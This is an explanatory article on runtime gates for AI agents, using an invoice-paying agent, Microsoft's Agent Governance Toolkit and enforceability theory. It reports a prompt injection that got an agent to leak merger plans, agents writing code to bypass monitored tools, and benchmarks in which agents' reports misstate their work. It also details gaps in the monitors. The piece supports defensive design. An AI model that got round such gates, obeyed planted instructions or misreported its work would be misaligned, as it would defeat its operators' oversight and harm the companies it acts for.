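# What runtime policy enforcement can and cannot guarantee about AI agent behaviour

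## Permission, conduct and results: three different things to check

Runtime policy enforcement uses a separate program to examine each action that running software is about to take, and to allow or block it before it has any effect. The idea comes from work on shared military computers in the early 1970s, and engineers now apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and chooses and takes actions through software tools, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying a bill. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is the person or company that runs it and offers its services, and sometimes one firm is both.

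*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots, and treats agents as a new case of the old problem of delegation. When someone (the principal) delegates a task, the agent knows things about its work that the principal does not, has discretion wherever the instructions leave something open, and may not serve the principal's interests. Software that blocks forbidden actions narrows the agent's discretion, but does much less about what the principal cannot see or whose interests the agent serves.

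### An agent with 1,000 invoices

Suppose a company uses an accounts agent to reconcile 1,000 supplier invoices and pay the valid ones, with a limit of 10,000 a day to any one supplier. The agent reconciles an invoice by matching it against the company's records of what it ordered, what arrived and what it has already paid. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), which describes a system built for such work, mentions difficulties such as supplier names that vary between documents, payments split across periods, and invoice dates that do not match payment records. And if the agent drops an invoice number, nobody can later detect that the same invoice came in twice.

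*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) lists the usual parts of an agent: a language model, a history of its actions so far, a set of tools, and often a longer-term memory. An agent that pays people also depends on credentials, the keys and passwords that a bank or ledger uses to recognise a legitimate request.

The model itself cannot reach the bank. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The operator's code sends the model its instructions and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, that names one tool and fills in its arguments, such as a payee and an amount. Ordinary code reads the call, runs the operation, and sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far. The model then outputs another call or a final answer. This repeats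 until the model stops making calls, which could take several thousand turns for 1,000 invoices. The ordered record of the agent's actions is its trace. Two runs over the same invoices can leave different traces because the model chooses each step as it goes. According to Kaptein and colleagues, this is why nobody can verify "the" behaviour of an agent in advance.

### What the company can ask afterwards

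When the agent finishes, it delivers the reconciled ledger, the payments and a report. In the report, the agent might state that it compared every invoice with a delivery record, paid 940 and rejected 60. The company now has three questions.

*Was each action permitted?* Perhaps one supplier received 11,000 on a Tuesday.

*Did the agent do what it says it did?* The trace might show that it opened only 700 delivery records.

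*Is the work correct?* The agent might have stayed within the limit and reported every step truthfully, but paid for goods that never arrived.

An authorised agent, meaning one whose actions all fall within its permissions, can still do poor work or report it inaccurately. In tests, agents do pass one of these checks and fail another. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen openly downloadable models on 24 office, household and technical tasks, including invoice matching. It scored separately whether the final state of the system was right, whether the agent had kept the rules of the process, and whether its report was supported by what it had actually seen. Of the 930 runs with all three scores, 276 reached the goal. In 3 of those 276 the agent broke a process rule, and in 8 its report lacked sufficient evidence.

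For those models, correctness failures were by far the most common. The 3 violations are a poor guide to what would happen under attack, since nobody in the experiment was trying to make the agents misbehave. One model kept every process rule but completed no task. Most of its tool calls were in a format that the surrounding software could not read, so it did almost nothing that could break a rule, just as an accounts agent that makes no payments cannot exceed the 10,000 limit.

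The gap between conduct and report is easiest to see in bookkeeping, where a program can recompute the totals. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and required both journal entries and a final balance sheet. It then replayed each model's entries through a ledger program. For four of the six models, the reported balance sheet was right 26 to 41 percentage points less often than the one computed from the model's entries. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced the right balance sheet 47% of the time, but the one it reported was right 7% of the time. This mismatch doesn't require deceit, since a model can summarise its own work incorrectly without intending to mislead. In a smaller set of tests on one model, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, which would misdirect an auditor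 who followed the citations.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a situation that any payment agent will eventually meet. A tool replied that an operation was "pending", when it had in fact gone through in only half the runs. The agent received this reply in 310 runs. In 235 of them it neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully tried again, and in 214 of those 235 it submitted its work anyway. None of the 116 such runs in which the operation had not gone through reached the goal. Trying again without checking is no safer. If the bank has already sent 3,000 and the agent sends it again, the supplier has 6,000, which is still well under the limit.

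In July 2026, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models for correctness on accounting tasks that accountants had written and solved. The best model averaged 56.4% on the experts' grading criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts, and a company with 1,000 invoices needs consistent results more than occasional excellent ones.

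### One payment, from proposal to effect

Of the three questions, only permission can often be settled by software before the agent acts. Suppose the agent proposes to pay 4,200 to a paper supplier that has already received 7,300 that day. A rule can apply to this payment at four points.

The earliest place to put the limit is the prompt, the text that the operator gives the model. The operator can write it there in plain English. The model processes it together with everything else in the conversation, including the invoices, some of which strangers wrote.

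The gate then checks the proposed action against the policy, a set of machine-readable rules about which actions are allowed and when. The operator's code holds the tool call and passes it to the gate, which adds 4,200 to 7,300 and blocks the payment because of the total, 11,500. A list of permitted tools could not do this, because the same payment would have been allowed in the morning. The gate has to keep a running total, and somebody has to decide what counts towards it. In *Agenra* (2026), a policy language and checker for agents, an allowed attempt uses up quota even if its outcome is unknown, which risks blocking too much rather than too little. The model also has to be told about the refusal. *Kairos* (2026), another enforcement system, includes such a notice so that the agent does not carry on as if the blocked action had gone through.

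If the gate allows the call, the payment tool runs. The tool can apply its own rules, such as refusing any account number that is not in the supplier register. Credentials should also be added at this stage. FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built and tested in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can attach a credential to a web request on the server after the request has passed the check, so the agent never needs to hold the bank key.

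The operating system sits below all this and controls the files and network connections that any program on the machine can use. It matters because an agent that can write and run code can bypass its tools. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a small program to send email directly, avoiding the email tool that its operator had put under control. Palumbo and colleagues concede that a raw network connection of this sort would escape FORGE. *Kairos* puts the monitor at the machine's input and output layer, where it can examine every event in both directions. Rules enforced at this level are probably coarser. Cutting off all traffic to a bank is easy, but enforcing a daily limit per supplier requires working out from that traffic who is paying whom.

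None of the four points helps once the money has been sent. *Kairos* treats an effect on an outside party as irreversible from the moment of sending.

### Why an instruction is a request and a gate is a constraint

Writing "never pay a supplier more than 10,000 a day" in a prompt makes an overpayment less likely, but the prompt cannot stop the overpayment if the model outputs it anyway. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish prompting, which lowers the probability of a violation, from removing a permission, which makes the action impossible.

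In one experiment by Palumbo and colleagues, an agent had access to classified files and an email tool, and its prompt included an instruction not to leak anything. It read a document in which an attacker had planted an order, disguised as a compliance audit, to send out top-secret merger plans. The agent sent the plans in all five trials. With a gate in place, it leaked nothing in any of three configurations, and the harmless emails still went through.

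In a second experiment, a team of agents looked up drug-safety information and had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database. With only prompts to restrain them, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries over 15 trials. With the gate they made none, because each blocked agent got approval before trying again. All 15 final answers were correct in both conditions, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the unauthorised queries.

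Those agents ran on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, which are now old models, and newer ones probably follow instructions better. Palumbo and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on customer-service work with the full rules in their prompts. The gate still blocked at least one action in 33 of 150 combinations of model and airline task, and in 72 of 342 for retail tasks. A better model can usefully reduce violations, but the operator still cannot promise the principal that there will be none.

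Gates can also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. In the airline tests they instead raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5%, apparently because a blocked agent had the chance to correct itself. On AgentDojo, a standard test of resistance to planted instructions, the gate cut the share of attacks that took effect from 14.1% to 0.2%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A company might well accept that trade-off for payments but not for drafting emails.

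A gate can also hold an action, such as a payment, until a person approves it. Kaptein and colleagues are wary of relying on this, because a reviewer with too many requests and too little time starts approving them without reading them carefully. It makes more sense for the policy to select the few payments that need human review.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

The attacks that still took effect on AgentDojo worked through the agent's final written reply, which did not pass through the gate. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a similar problem. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs on it. Anderson's panel assumed that one of these users might be malicious. The operating systems of the time contained more than 100,000 instructions, most with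 unrestricted access to memory, and nobody could check that much code for flaws.

Anderson's answer was to leave most of that code unverified and to concentrate the security in one small part, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

- It must always be invoked. An action that can reach the world by another route is outside the guarantee.
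- It must be tamper-proof. If the program under control can alter the monitor, the monitor's approval means nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can establish that it is correct.

AI agents fit this design closely, with the language model as the untrusted program. Nobody can read through a large model and certify that it will respect a payment limit, but a person can check a few pages of code that add up the day's payments. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a fixed policy outside the model as the dominant defence for agents, and Microsoft's governance toolkit follows the same pattern. *Agenra* goes furthest on the third requirement, since its core functions have machine-checked proofs. Its guarantee covers only the policy as written, so if the company forgot to include a rule, even a perfectly verified monitor will allow the action that rule would have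 blocked.

Older design principles give some protection against forgotten rules. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight, and computer security courses still teach them from the original page, as *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017) did. The most important for agents is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Another, fail-safe defaults, refuses every action unless there is a positive reason to allow it. A mistake in such a system tends to block a legitimate action, which people quickly complain about, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets through an action that should have been blocked, possibly for months.

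For the accounts agent, this means read access to invoices, orders and delivery records, and a payment tool that can pay only registered suppliers. The agent does not need to edit the supplier register, so it should have no tool for doing so and no credential that would let it build one. Then, even if a forged letter announcing a supplier's "new bank details" fools the model, the agent cannot change the account that receives the money.

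## How a governance toolkit checks an agent's actions

On 2 April 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, seven free, open-source packages for controlling what agents do, so a company no longer has to build a gate for its accounts agent from scratch. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* compares agents to untrusted programs that share a computer, the problem Anderson's panel worked on in 1972. Like an operating system, the toolkit holds each action until a policy engine has returned a decision. Some of the other packages deal with agents' identities, trust scores and a marketplace for plugins.

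Microsoft also ran a small internal test of the alternative, relying only on rules in the prompt. It used 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and more than a quarter of the adversarial scenarios ended in a violation.

### One payment through the toolkit

Suppose the accounts agent has matched an invoice for 6,200 from a packaging supplier that has already received 1,500 that day. The model outputs a call to the payment tool. The operator has probably built the agent on a framework, a software library that runs the loop between model and tools. Most frameworks let developers insert their own code, called middleware, between the steps of this loop. The toolkit uses middleware to intercept the call before the payment tool runs, so the operator does not have to rewrite the agent.

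*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) gives sample code for a bank's loan assistant with four pieces of middleware. One writes the audit log, one evaluates the policy, one limits the agent to a list of named tools, and one looks for unusual behaviour. The agent has a tool for approving small loans, but that tool isn't on the list, so any call to it will fail.

For the accounts agent, a policy might look like this in plain pseudo-code:

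```
If no rule matches: DENY

1. If the tool only reads invoices, orders or deliveries: ALLOW
2. If the tool is pay_supplier
   and the payee is not in the supplier register: DENY
3. If the tool is pay_supplier
   and paid_today(payee) + amount > 10,000: DENY
4. If the tool is pay_supplier
   and amount > 5,000: ASK A HUMAN
5. If the tool is pay_supplier: ALLOW
```

The engine tries the rules in order of priority and stops at the first one that matches. The packaging supplier is in the register, so rule 2 does not match. The payment would bring the day's total to 7,700, so rule 3 does not match either. Rule 4 matches, so the payment waits for a person. If somebody moved rule 5 to the top, the agent could pay any amount to anyone, even though the 10,000 limit would still be in the file and appear to be in force.

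The toolkit has handled human approval in two ways. In Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*, a draft specification from May 2026, approval is a single setting for the whole agent, and while it is on, the standard checker denies every tool call. An operator who wants approval only for large payments needs a separate approval workflow. Microsoft's newer *Agent Control Specification* has a separate verdict, "escalate", for actions that need approval. The operator's code must then pass the action to an approver, or block it if there is none. A request that times out is also denied, according to Microsoft's *agt-policies*, the Python package for this newer layer.

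Once the accountant approves, the operator's code runs the payment tool and returns the bank's reply to the model. Whatever the verdict, the engine writes an audit entry with the name of the policy, the rule that matched, the action taken, the time, and a snapshot of the information the engine had. The toolkit also chains its log entries so that later tampering can be detected.

### Writing the rules, and what happens without one

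The simplest rules are written in YAML, a plain text format for settings. In the May draft, a YAML rule has one condition, made of a field, a comparison and a value, such as "amount, greater than, 5,000". Rule 3 does not fit, because it adds two numbers and checks which tool the agent is calling. The operator can compute the new daily total in ordinary code and pass it to the engine as an extra field. Version 4.1.0, released in June, added conditions that depend on time and cost, which may make this easier.

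The operator can also write the rule in Rego or Cedar, which can combine conditions. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, and Cedar is an authorisation language from Amazon. Microsoft considers both mature, but neither has a built-in representation of an agent's loop, so other software has to determine when to evaluate the rules and what information to supply. In the May draft, the toolkit evaluates Rego and Cedar rules only if no YAML rule has matched. A broad YAML rule that allows all payments would therefore keep a careful Rego rule for payments from ever running.

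If a rule refers to a field that does not exist, the draft treats the condition as not matching and raises no error. For example, if an update to the payment tool renames "amount" to "total", rules 3 and 4 stop matching, the engine moves on to rule 5, and every payment to a registered supplier goes through. Putting the limit inside the permission prevents this, so that rule 5 allows a payment only if the new daily total is at most 10,000. The same renaming would then stop all payments, and the accounts staff would soon notice the problem.

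That remedy works only because the sample policy denies any action that no rule allows. By default, however, the toolkit's draft engine allows an action if no rule matches it, and allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy. Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit*, a copy of the project's introduction, includes a sample file named "production-policy" that allows actions by default and then denies destructive ones.

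A later Microsoft sample, for an agent that can read files but not change them, also allows actions by default. *Pairing the Agent Framework Harness with the Agent Governance Toolkit* (The AI Wire, 2026) reports that the sample's author recommends denying by default in production, so that a tool added by a software update stays blocked until somebody permits it. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Denying by default takes more work at the start because somebody has to list every tool the agent legitimately needs.

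If the engine hits an unexpected error, the draft requires it to deny the action. But the draft is inconsistent about what happens when a Rego or Cedar engine fails to return a decision. One clause requires a denial, while another calls for skipping the failed engine and using the default, which may be "allow". An operator who sets the default to "deny" gets a denial under either clause.

A large company can keep one policy file for the whole company and others for departments. A department's rule cannot override a company-wide denial, even if the rule has a higher priority. However, the draft also lets a department's file declare that it inherits nothing, which removes the company's rules from the department's chain of policies. It therefore matters who can edit these files, and the accounts agent shouldn't be able to.

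### Execution rings

In addition to applying the policy, the toolkit gives each agent a general privilege level. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) defines four levels, called rings after the privilege levels in computer processors. An agent's trust score, a number based largely on its past conduct, helps determine its ring.

| Ring | Actions | Who gets it | Default access to network and files | Requests per second |
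|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, sandbox | Read-only | Any new agent | None | 5 |
| 2, standard | Reversible | Score above 0.60 | Listed sites, permitted folders | 20 |
| 1, privileged | Irreversible | Score above 0.95, plus consensus | Unrestricted | 50 |
| 0, root | Administering the system | No agent without a human engineer's sign-off | Unrestricted | 100 |

According to Microsoft's *ADR 0002* (2026), a record of the design decision, the toolkit uses rings because a fixed role such as "accounts clerk" does not express whether an action can be undone or how risky the agent has become while running.

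The accounts agent needs only ring 3 to read invoices, but it needs ring 1 to make payments because they are irreversible. By default, ring 1 also lets it start other programs and gives it unrestricted access to files and the network. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent that only needs to pay registered suppliers should have none of this extra access. The toolkit can raise an agent to a more privileged ring for five minutes by default and an hour at most, but this doesn't narrow the access. Operators can set narrower defaults, and probably should do so for payments.

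The rings were also weaker at launch than their description suggested. They did not enforce real isolation until version 3.6.0, dated 12 May 2026, whose notes in Microsoft's *Releases* describe them as "previously stubs". The draft of 17 May includes the data structures for quarantine, which is meant to isolate a misbehaving agent for a few minutes, but states that the software does not yet enforce it.

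### Limits, circuit breakers and the kill switch

The toolkit uses a token bucket to limit how fast an agent can make requests. Each request uses a token, and the bucket refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. In ring 1, an agent can make 100 requests in a burst and then 50 a second. This protects computer systems from overload but does little to prevent financial loss. Under the sample policy, the agent could send 100 payments of 5,000 to different suppliers almost at once, totalling 500,000, without breaking a rule or asking anyone for approval. Preventing this requires a cap on total payments as well as the cap per supplier.

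The toolkit also limits the number of tool calls, by default to ten per request. An agent working through 1,000 invoices would need a far higher limit. An operator in a hurry could misread the settings, because a call limit of zero blocks every call but an empty list of allowed tools permits every tool.

Agents that each stay within their own limits can together exceed the company's. For example, if two accounts agents each pay 6,000 to one supplier, the supplier receives 12,000. Siddique describes a collective policy that adds up a measure across all the agents in a workflow. In the sample code, three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls within a minute, and the total of 105 triggers a slowdown because it exceeds the shared limit of 100. The same method could add up payments, as long as every agent's payments reach the same counter.

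A circuit breaker stops further calls to a service that keeps failing. Microsoft's example is an agent that retries calls to a faulty tool server so aggressively that it brings down other services too. The greater danger with payments is that some that appear to have failed have gone through.

The kill switch is the last resort. It first tries to hand the agent's unfinished steps to a substitute, then calls a function the operator has registered to stop the agent. If no function is registered, or the function fails or takes longer than five seconds, the switch records that it did not terminate the agent, which may still be running. In the draft, the switch then removes the agent from its register even though the attempt failed, so using the switch again may do nothing. The company should have another way to stop the agent's payments, such as revoking its access at the bank.

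### What a check costs in time

Microsoft reports that 99% of rule checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds. A third-party summary, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, gives a median of 0.012 milliseconds for a single rule. At 0.1 milliseconds each, checks on 5,000 tool calls would add half a second to the whole invoice run, which is negligible compared with the time the model takes to choose its steps.

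The headline latency figure covers only the rule engine. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor* reports 0.268 milliseconds for a full governance pipeline. Messages between agents on different machines take much longer. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists 1 to 3 milliseconds for verifying a signature, 1 to 10 for the network, and 10 to 50 for the handshake when two agents first make contact. Microsoft estimates 5 to 50 milliseconds overall for each governed message. None of these figures includes time spent waiting for human approval, which could take minutes or days, or for a second model's answer if the policy relies on one.

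The middleware usually runs in the same process (the same running program) as the agent. This arrangement is the fastest because it avoids communication delays, but it is also the easiest to tamper with. Microsoft warns in the May draft that a compromised agent could alter the information on which the engine bases its verdict. An agent that runs its own code inside that process might be able to do this, but one that can only fill in tool calls has little opportunity. For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends evaluating the policy in a separate process or signing the information. These measures come closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof, but they make the checks somewhat slower.

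### The limits Microsoft documents

In its list of limitations, Microsoft claims much less for the toolkit than the trade publication Cloud Wars does, which wrote that the toolkit's core functions make agents "incapable of misbehaving".

The toolkit governs an agent's actions but not its reasoning. It can block a forbidden tool, but it does not detect whether the content passed to a permitted tool is made up, or whether a planted instruction has corrupted the agent's reasoning. It also does not check where the agent's documents came from or whether they are up to date. If a registered supplier invoices for goods that never arrived and the agent accepts the invoice, the engine will allow the payment because both the call and the amount are permitted.

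As documented, the toolkit also does not connect steps that are harmless individually but harmful together. In Microsoft's example, an agent is allowed to read a database and post to a chat service, and it posts the customer list in a public channel. The accounts agent could leak suppliers' bank details in a similar way if it also had an email tool. Microsoft suggests partial measures, such as blocking text that looks like personal data and capping the number of calls.

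The audit log records attempts and verdicts, but not whether the action achieved anything. If a web service reports success but returns stale data, the log entry still reads "action allowed, executed". Microsoft's article in April described the logs as recording execution outcomes too, but the list of limitations describes them more narrowly. For the accounts agent, an entry for an allowed payment does not prove that the supplier has the money. Zhu and colleagues' agents often submitted their work while an operation was still "pending", and log entries of this kind would not have shown the problem.

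The toolkit also does not track or revoke credentials. An agent that receives an email key for one task may still hold it during the next, and an attacker who gains control of the agent during the second task could use the key to send email. Short-lived keys reduce this danger, as does keeping keys away from the agent.

The last limitation arises because the toolkit allows every action by default. If a developer connects it to an agent but forgets to load the policy files, the dashboard will show the agent as "governed" while every action passes. Microsoft advises operators to switch on strict mode, which denies actions by default, and to run a command that lists the loaded policies. A simpler check is to try a payment that the policy should block and see whether it goes through.

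### Which fixes have arrived

Microsoft announced fixes for most of these gaps and has delivered some. Version 3.5.0, in May 2026, added the collective limits and a way for agents to declare their plans in advance. Version 4.0.0, on 1 June, added credential injection, so that the agent does not have to hold the keys. It also fixed more than fifteen security problems, including ways to bypass authorisation. In the newer policy layer, the software now will not proceed if rules exist but no checkpoint uses them. The release notes up to June do not mention the promised checks on whether an action succeeded.

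Version 4.1.0 followed on 9 June. The official package page, Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, labels it a public preview, so its interfaces may still change. In an assessment also titled *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the consultancy Rubinlake names no later version, found no documented production deployments, and notes that one maintainer does most of the work. Outside testers have found weaknesses in the toolkit.

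Microsoft is putting similar controls into its commercial products. In November, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* presented runtime controls for its Foundry platform and a compliance view that shows whether all of a company's agents have them.

### Approving a plan before the agent acts

Siddique describes a process with four stages for holding an agent to a plan. The agent declares which actions it intends to take, a person or a system approves them, the toolkit checks each action against the plan as the agent works, and at the end the toolkit confirms that the agent's actions matched the plan. If one agent delegates to another, the second can receive only part of the first one's permissions.

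A setting determines what happens when the agent departs from its plan. A "hard block" denies the unplanned action, while a "soft block" lets it proceed but lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert. Siddique's sample uses a soft block for a plan that includes transferring funds. That is fine for a demonstration but a poor choice for real payments, because an alert doesn't reverse a payment.

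Declaring a plan is also difficult for the accounts agent because it cannot know which invoices to pay until it has read them. The most it can declare beforehand is something like "pay registered suppliers up to the limit", which adds little to the policy. It would make more sense to split the job. The agent could reconcile all 1,000 invoices with read-only access, then declare an exact list of payments for an accountant to approve, and the gate could hard-block anything not on the list. This would protect the company if the agent later departed from the list, but it would not stop a payment that was already wrong when the accountant approved it.

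### The Agent Control Specification

A company that builds agents on three frameworks has to write the same rule three times, because each framework has its own places for inserting checks. Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification on 2 June 2026 to address this problem. Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* warns against confusing it with the Agent Control Standard, which has the same initials and was released six days earlier by the security startup Zenity.

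The operator writes one file that states which policy applies at each of eight points: when the agent starts, when it receives the user's input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, when it produces its final output, and when it shuts down. Checking the final output matters because the attacks that got past the gate in Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo tests worked through the agent's final reply. A fixed rule can catch an account number in that reply but is unlikely to recognise a cleverly worded lie.

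At each checkpoint, the operator's code sends the engine a snapshot of the situation, which can include labels for sensitive material the agent has read. The engine returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate or transform. "Transform" replaces the content with a changed version, for example one with an account number blacked out. In Microsoft's worked example, a rule forbids an agent from emailing anyone outside the company, and the same file produces the same denial for programs written in two programming languages.

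In Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the engine only evaluates policies, while the operator's code supplies the information and enforces the verdict. The engine keeps no memory between calls, so a verdict is easy to reproduce from the same inputs, as long as any classifier or model that the policy consults also gives the same answer. Without that memory, the operator's code has to keep track of the daily payment total. The new layer denies an action if the counter is malformed, but if the code sends a plausible but wrong total, the engine will apply the rule to that total as usual.

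Timing can cause the same error. Suppose a supplier has already received 4,000 that day, and two more payments of 4,000 reach the gate at once. Both snapshots may show only the first 4,000, so the engine would allow both payments, and the supplier would receive 12,000 that day. The operator's code can prevent this by reserving each amount before it requests the next verdict, much as *Agenra* does with its quotas.

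### Two narrower gates

PolicyLayer, a competing vendor, keeps the counter in the gate. Its sample policy for a payment tool keeps a daily total of charges and refuses any single charge above $500 or any charge that would take the total past $10,000. This is close to what the accounts agent needs, though the sample has one total for all charges instead of one per supplier. PolicyLayer says the gate always gives the same result for the same input but cannot catch an attack for which nobody wrote a rule.

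GitHub, the code-hosting company, relies less on detailed rules than on limiting what an agent can do. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes its system for running agents on software projects. The agents have read-only access, and their comments and other results go through a separate channel that limits how many they can post. A comment posted this way cannot trigger another workflow, which prevents endless loops. The system also uses time limits and manual review points. An accounts agent could work the same way, without a payment tool. It would submit a list of proposed payments, and an ordinary program would check each one against the register and the daily limit before paying it.

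## Which rules can be enforced with certainty

A gate can guarantee that no supplier receives more than 10,000 a day, but not that the agent pays every valid invoice, because it can block actions but cannot make the agent act. Better engineering would not remove this limit. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory behind it decades ago, for ordinary programs.

### Safety and liveness

In this theory, a rule is the set of traces that obey it. A prefix is the part of a trace up to some step, and a bad prefix is one where every continuation breaks the rule. For example, once the agent has paid one supplier 11,000 on a Tuesday, the trace breaks the daily limit whatever the agent does afterwards.

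The standard definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. A rule *P* is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. Write σ for a trace, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and β for a continuation. Then *P* is a safety property if:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]β ∉ P for every β

In other words, every violation happens at some definite point, and anyone reading the trace can recognise it there.

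A liveness property P has no bad prefixes, meaning that every finite trace α has some continuation β such that αβ ∈ P. An example is "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice." If an invoice is still unpaid after 5,000 steps, the agent could pay it at step 5,001, so a gate cannot detect a violation at any step.

Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule combines one of each. The safety part forbids every trace that has a bad prefix. The liveness part forbids only traces that break the rule without having a bad prefix. It is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation that it permits: if the trace contains a bad prefix, any continuation is permitted, and if it doesn't, some continuation obeys the whole rule.

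The rule "pay each valid invoice exactly once" has a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part is "never pay an invalid invoice, and never pay the same one twice", and the liveness part is "eventually pay every valid one". A gate can at best enforce the safety part.

### What a monitor can do by stopping a program

Fifteen years later, Schneider asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. Reference monitors of the kind Anderson proposed work this way, as do firewalls. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or would have done in a different run, so it must judge each run by itself. It cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might end first. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Rules that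 meet these conditions are safety properties, so they are the only rules such a monitor can enforce.

Schneider represents the monitor as an automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads the program's steps. One example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads one. That state has no transition for sending, so any attempt to send a message stops the program. The automaton needs only one bit of memory to connect two steps that are harmless individually. Microsoft's toolkit, as documented, does not connect steps this way.

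In another example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. The automaton can block every action by the seller's program except delivery, but the program can still halt without delivering anything.

Not every safety property is enforceable, either. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for access" is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment. But a monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit is 60 execution steps instead of 60 seconds, the rule becomes enforceable, because stopping the program also stops the count. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by separating actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. For the accounts agent, "pay every valid invoice within 30 days" has the same problem, because software can raise an alarm on day 29 but can't stop the deadline from passing.

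### Holding an action back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also change the sequence of actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can end a program, suppress one of its actions, or insert new ones. An edit automaton can delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later.

An edit automaton can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. It holds each payment until the program produces the confirmation, then releases both. If the confirmation never comes, the payment is never released, and the rule still holds. A queue that holds payments until an accountant approves them works in a similar way.

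Holding a payment in a queue until it is confirmed only works if the confirmation can come before the payment takes effect. An accountant can sign off on a payment in advance, but a supplier can't issue a receipt for money it hasn't received, so a queue that waited for the receipt would never release the payment.

### Ray's theorem for irreversible actions

Most gates for agents have no such buffer. They must decide on each action when the agent proposes it, and a payment or an email can't be undone once it goes through. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out exactly which rules a gate can enforce under these conditions.

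The gate decides using the actions that have taken effect so far, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list, Π, of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the payee is in the supplier register. To enforce a rule, the gate must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it never alters a run whose proposals all comply. Without the transparency requirement, enforcement would be trivial, since a gate that blocks everything is usually sound.

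Let Good(*P*) be the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix. RA[T; Π] stands for the sets of traces that a certain type of machine can recognise. The machine has a finite number of states, a few registers for data such as a supplier's name, and counters, including one for each supplier if necessary. T specifies which tests and updates it can use. For any rule *P* that at least one trace obeys, the theorem is:

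some gate of this type enforces P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

The right-to-left direction of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the recognising machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the machine into a bad state. A blocked action has no effect, so the machine stays in the same state. The allowed actions therefore always form a good prefix, and a compliant agent is never blocked.

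To show that a gate can enforce only safety properties, suppose that a gate enforces *P* but *P* is not a safety property. Then some trace x breaks *P* without having a bad prefix, so every prefix of x is also the beginning of a compliant trace. Let the agent propose the steps of x one at a time. At each step, the gate has the same information as it would in a compliant run that has matched x up to that point. Transparency requires the gate to allow the step in the compliant run, so it allows the step here too. The gate therefore allows all of x, which breaks *P*, so it is not sound, contradicting the assumption that it enforces *P*.

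Finally, Good(*P*) is recognisable by a procedure that runs the gate on any finite trace and accepts the trace if the gate blocks nothing. This procedure accepts exactly the traces in Good(*P*).

The argument about x depends on the ordinary meaning of soundness, which is that the complete trace obeys the rule. Ray's formal definition requires only that no prefix be bad. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so under this definition a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing it. The theorem holds under the ordinary meaning, which its proof uses.

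A gate can enforce with certainty only rules that are safety properties, even if it can randomise its decisions or replace one action with another. The theorem also assumes that the answers to the questions in Π are correct. A lookup in the supplier register can satisfy this assumption, but a model asked whether an email contains personal data will sometimes be wrong.

### A payment cap, worked through

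The daily limit is a safety property that a counter can recognise. For each supplier k and day w, the machine stores the amount spent so far, and it allows a payment of v if

spent(k, w) + v ≤ 10,000

Suppose the agent proposes four payments to the same supplier on one day.

| Proposed payment | Spent before | Total if allowed | Verdict | Spent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | Allow | 4,000 |
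| 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | Allow | 9,000 |
| 2,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 | Block | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | Allow | 10,000 |

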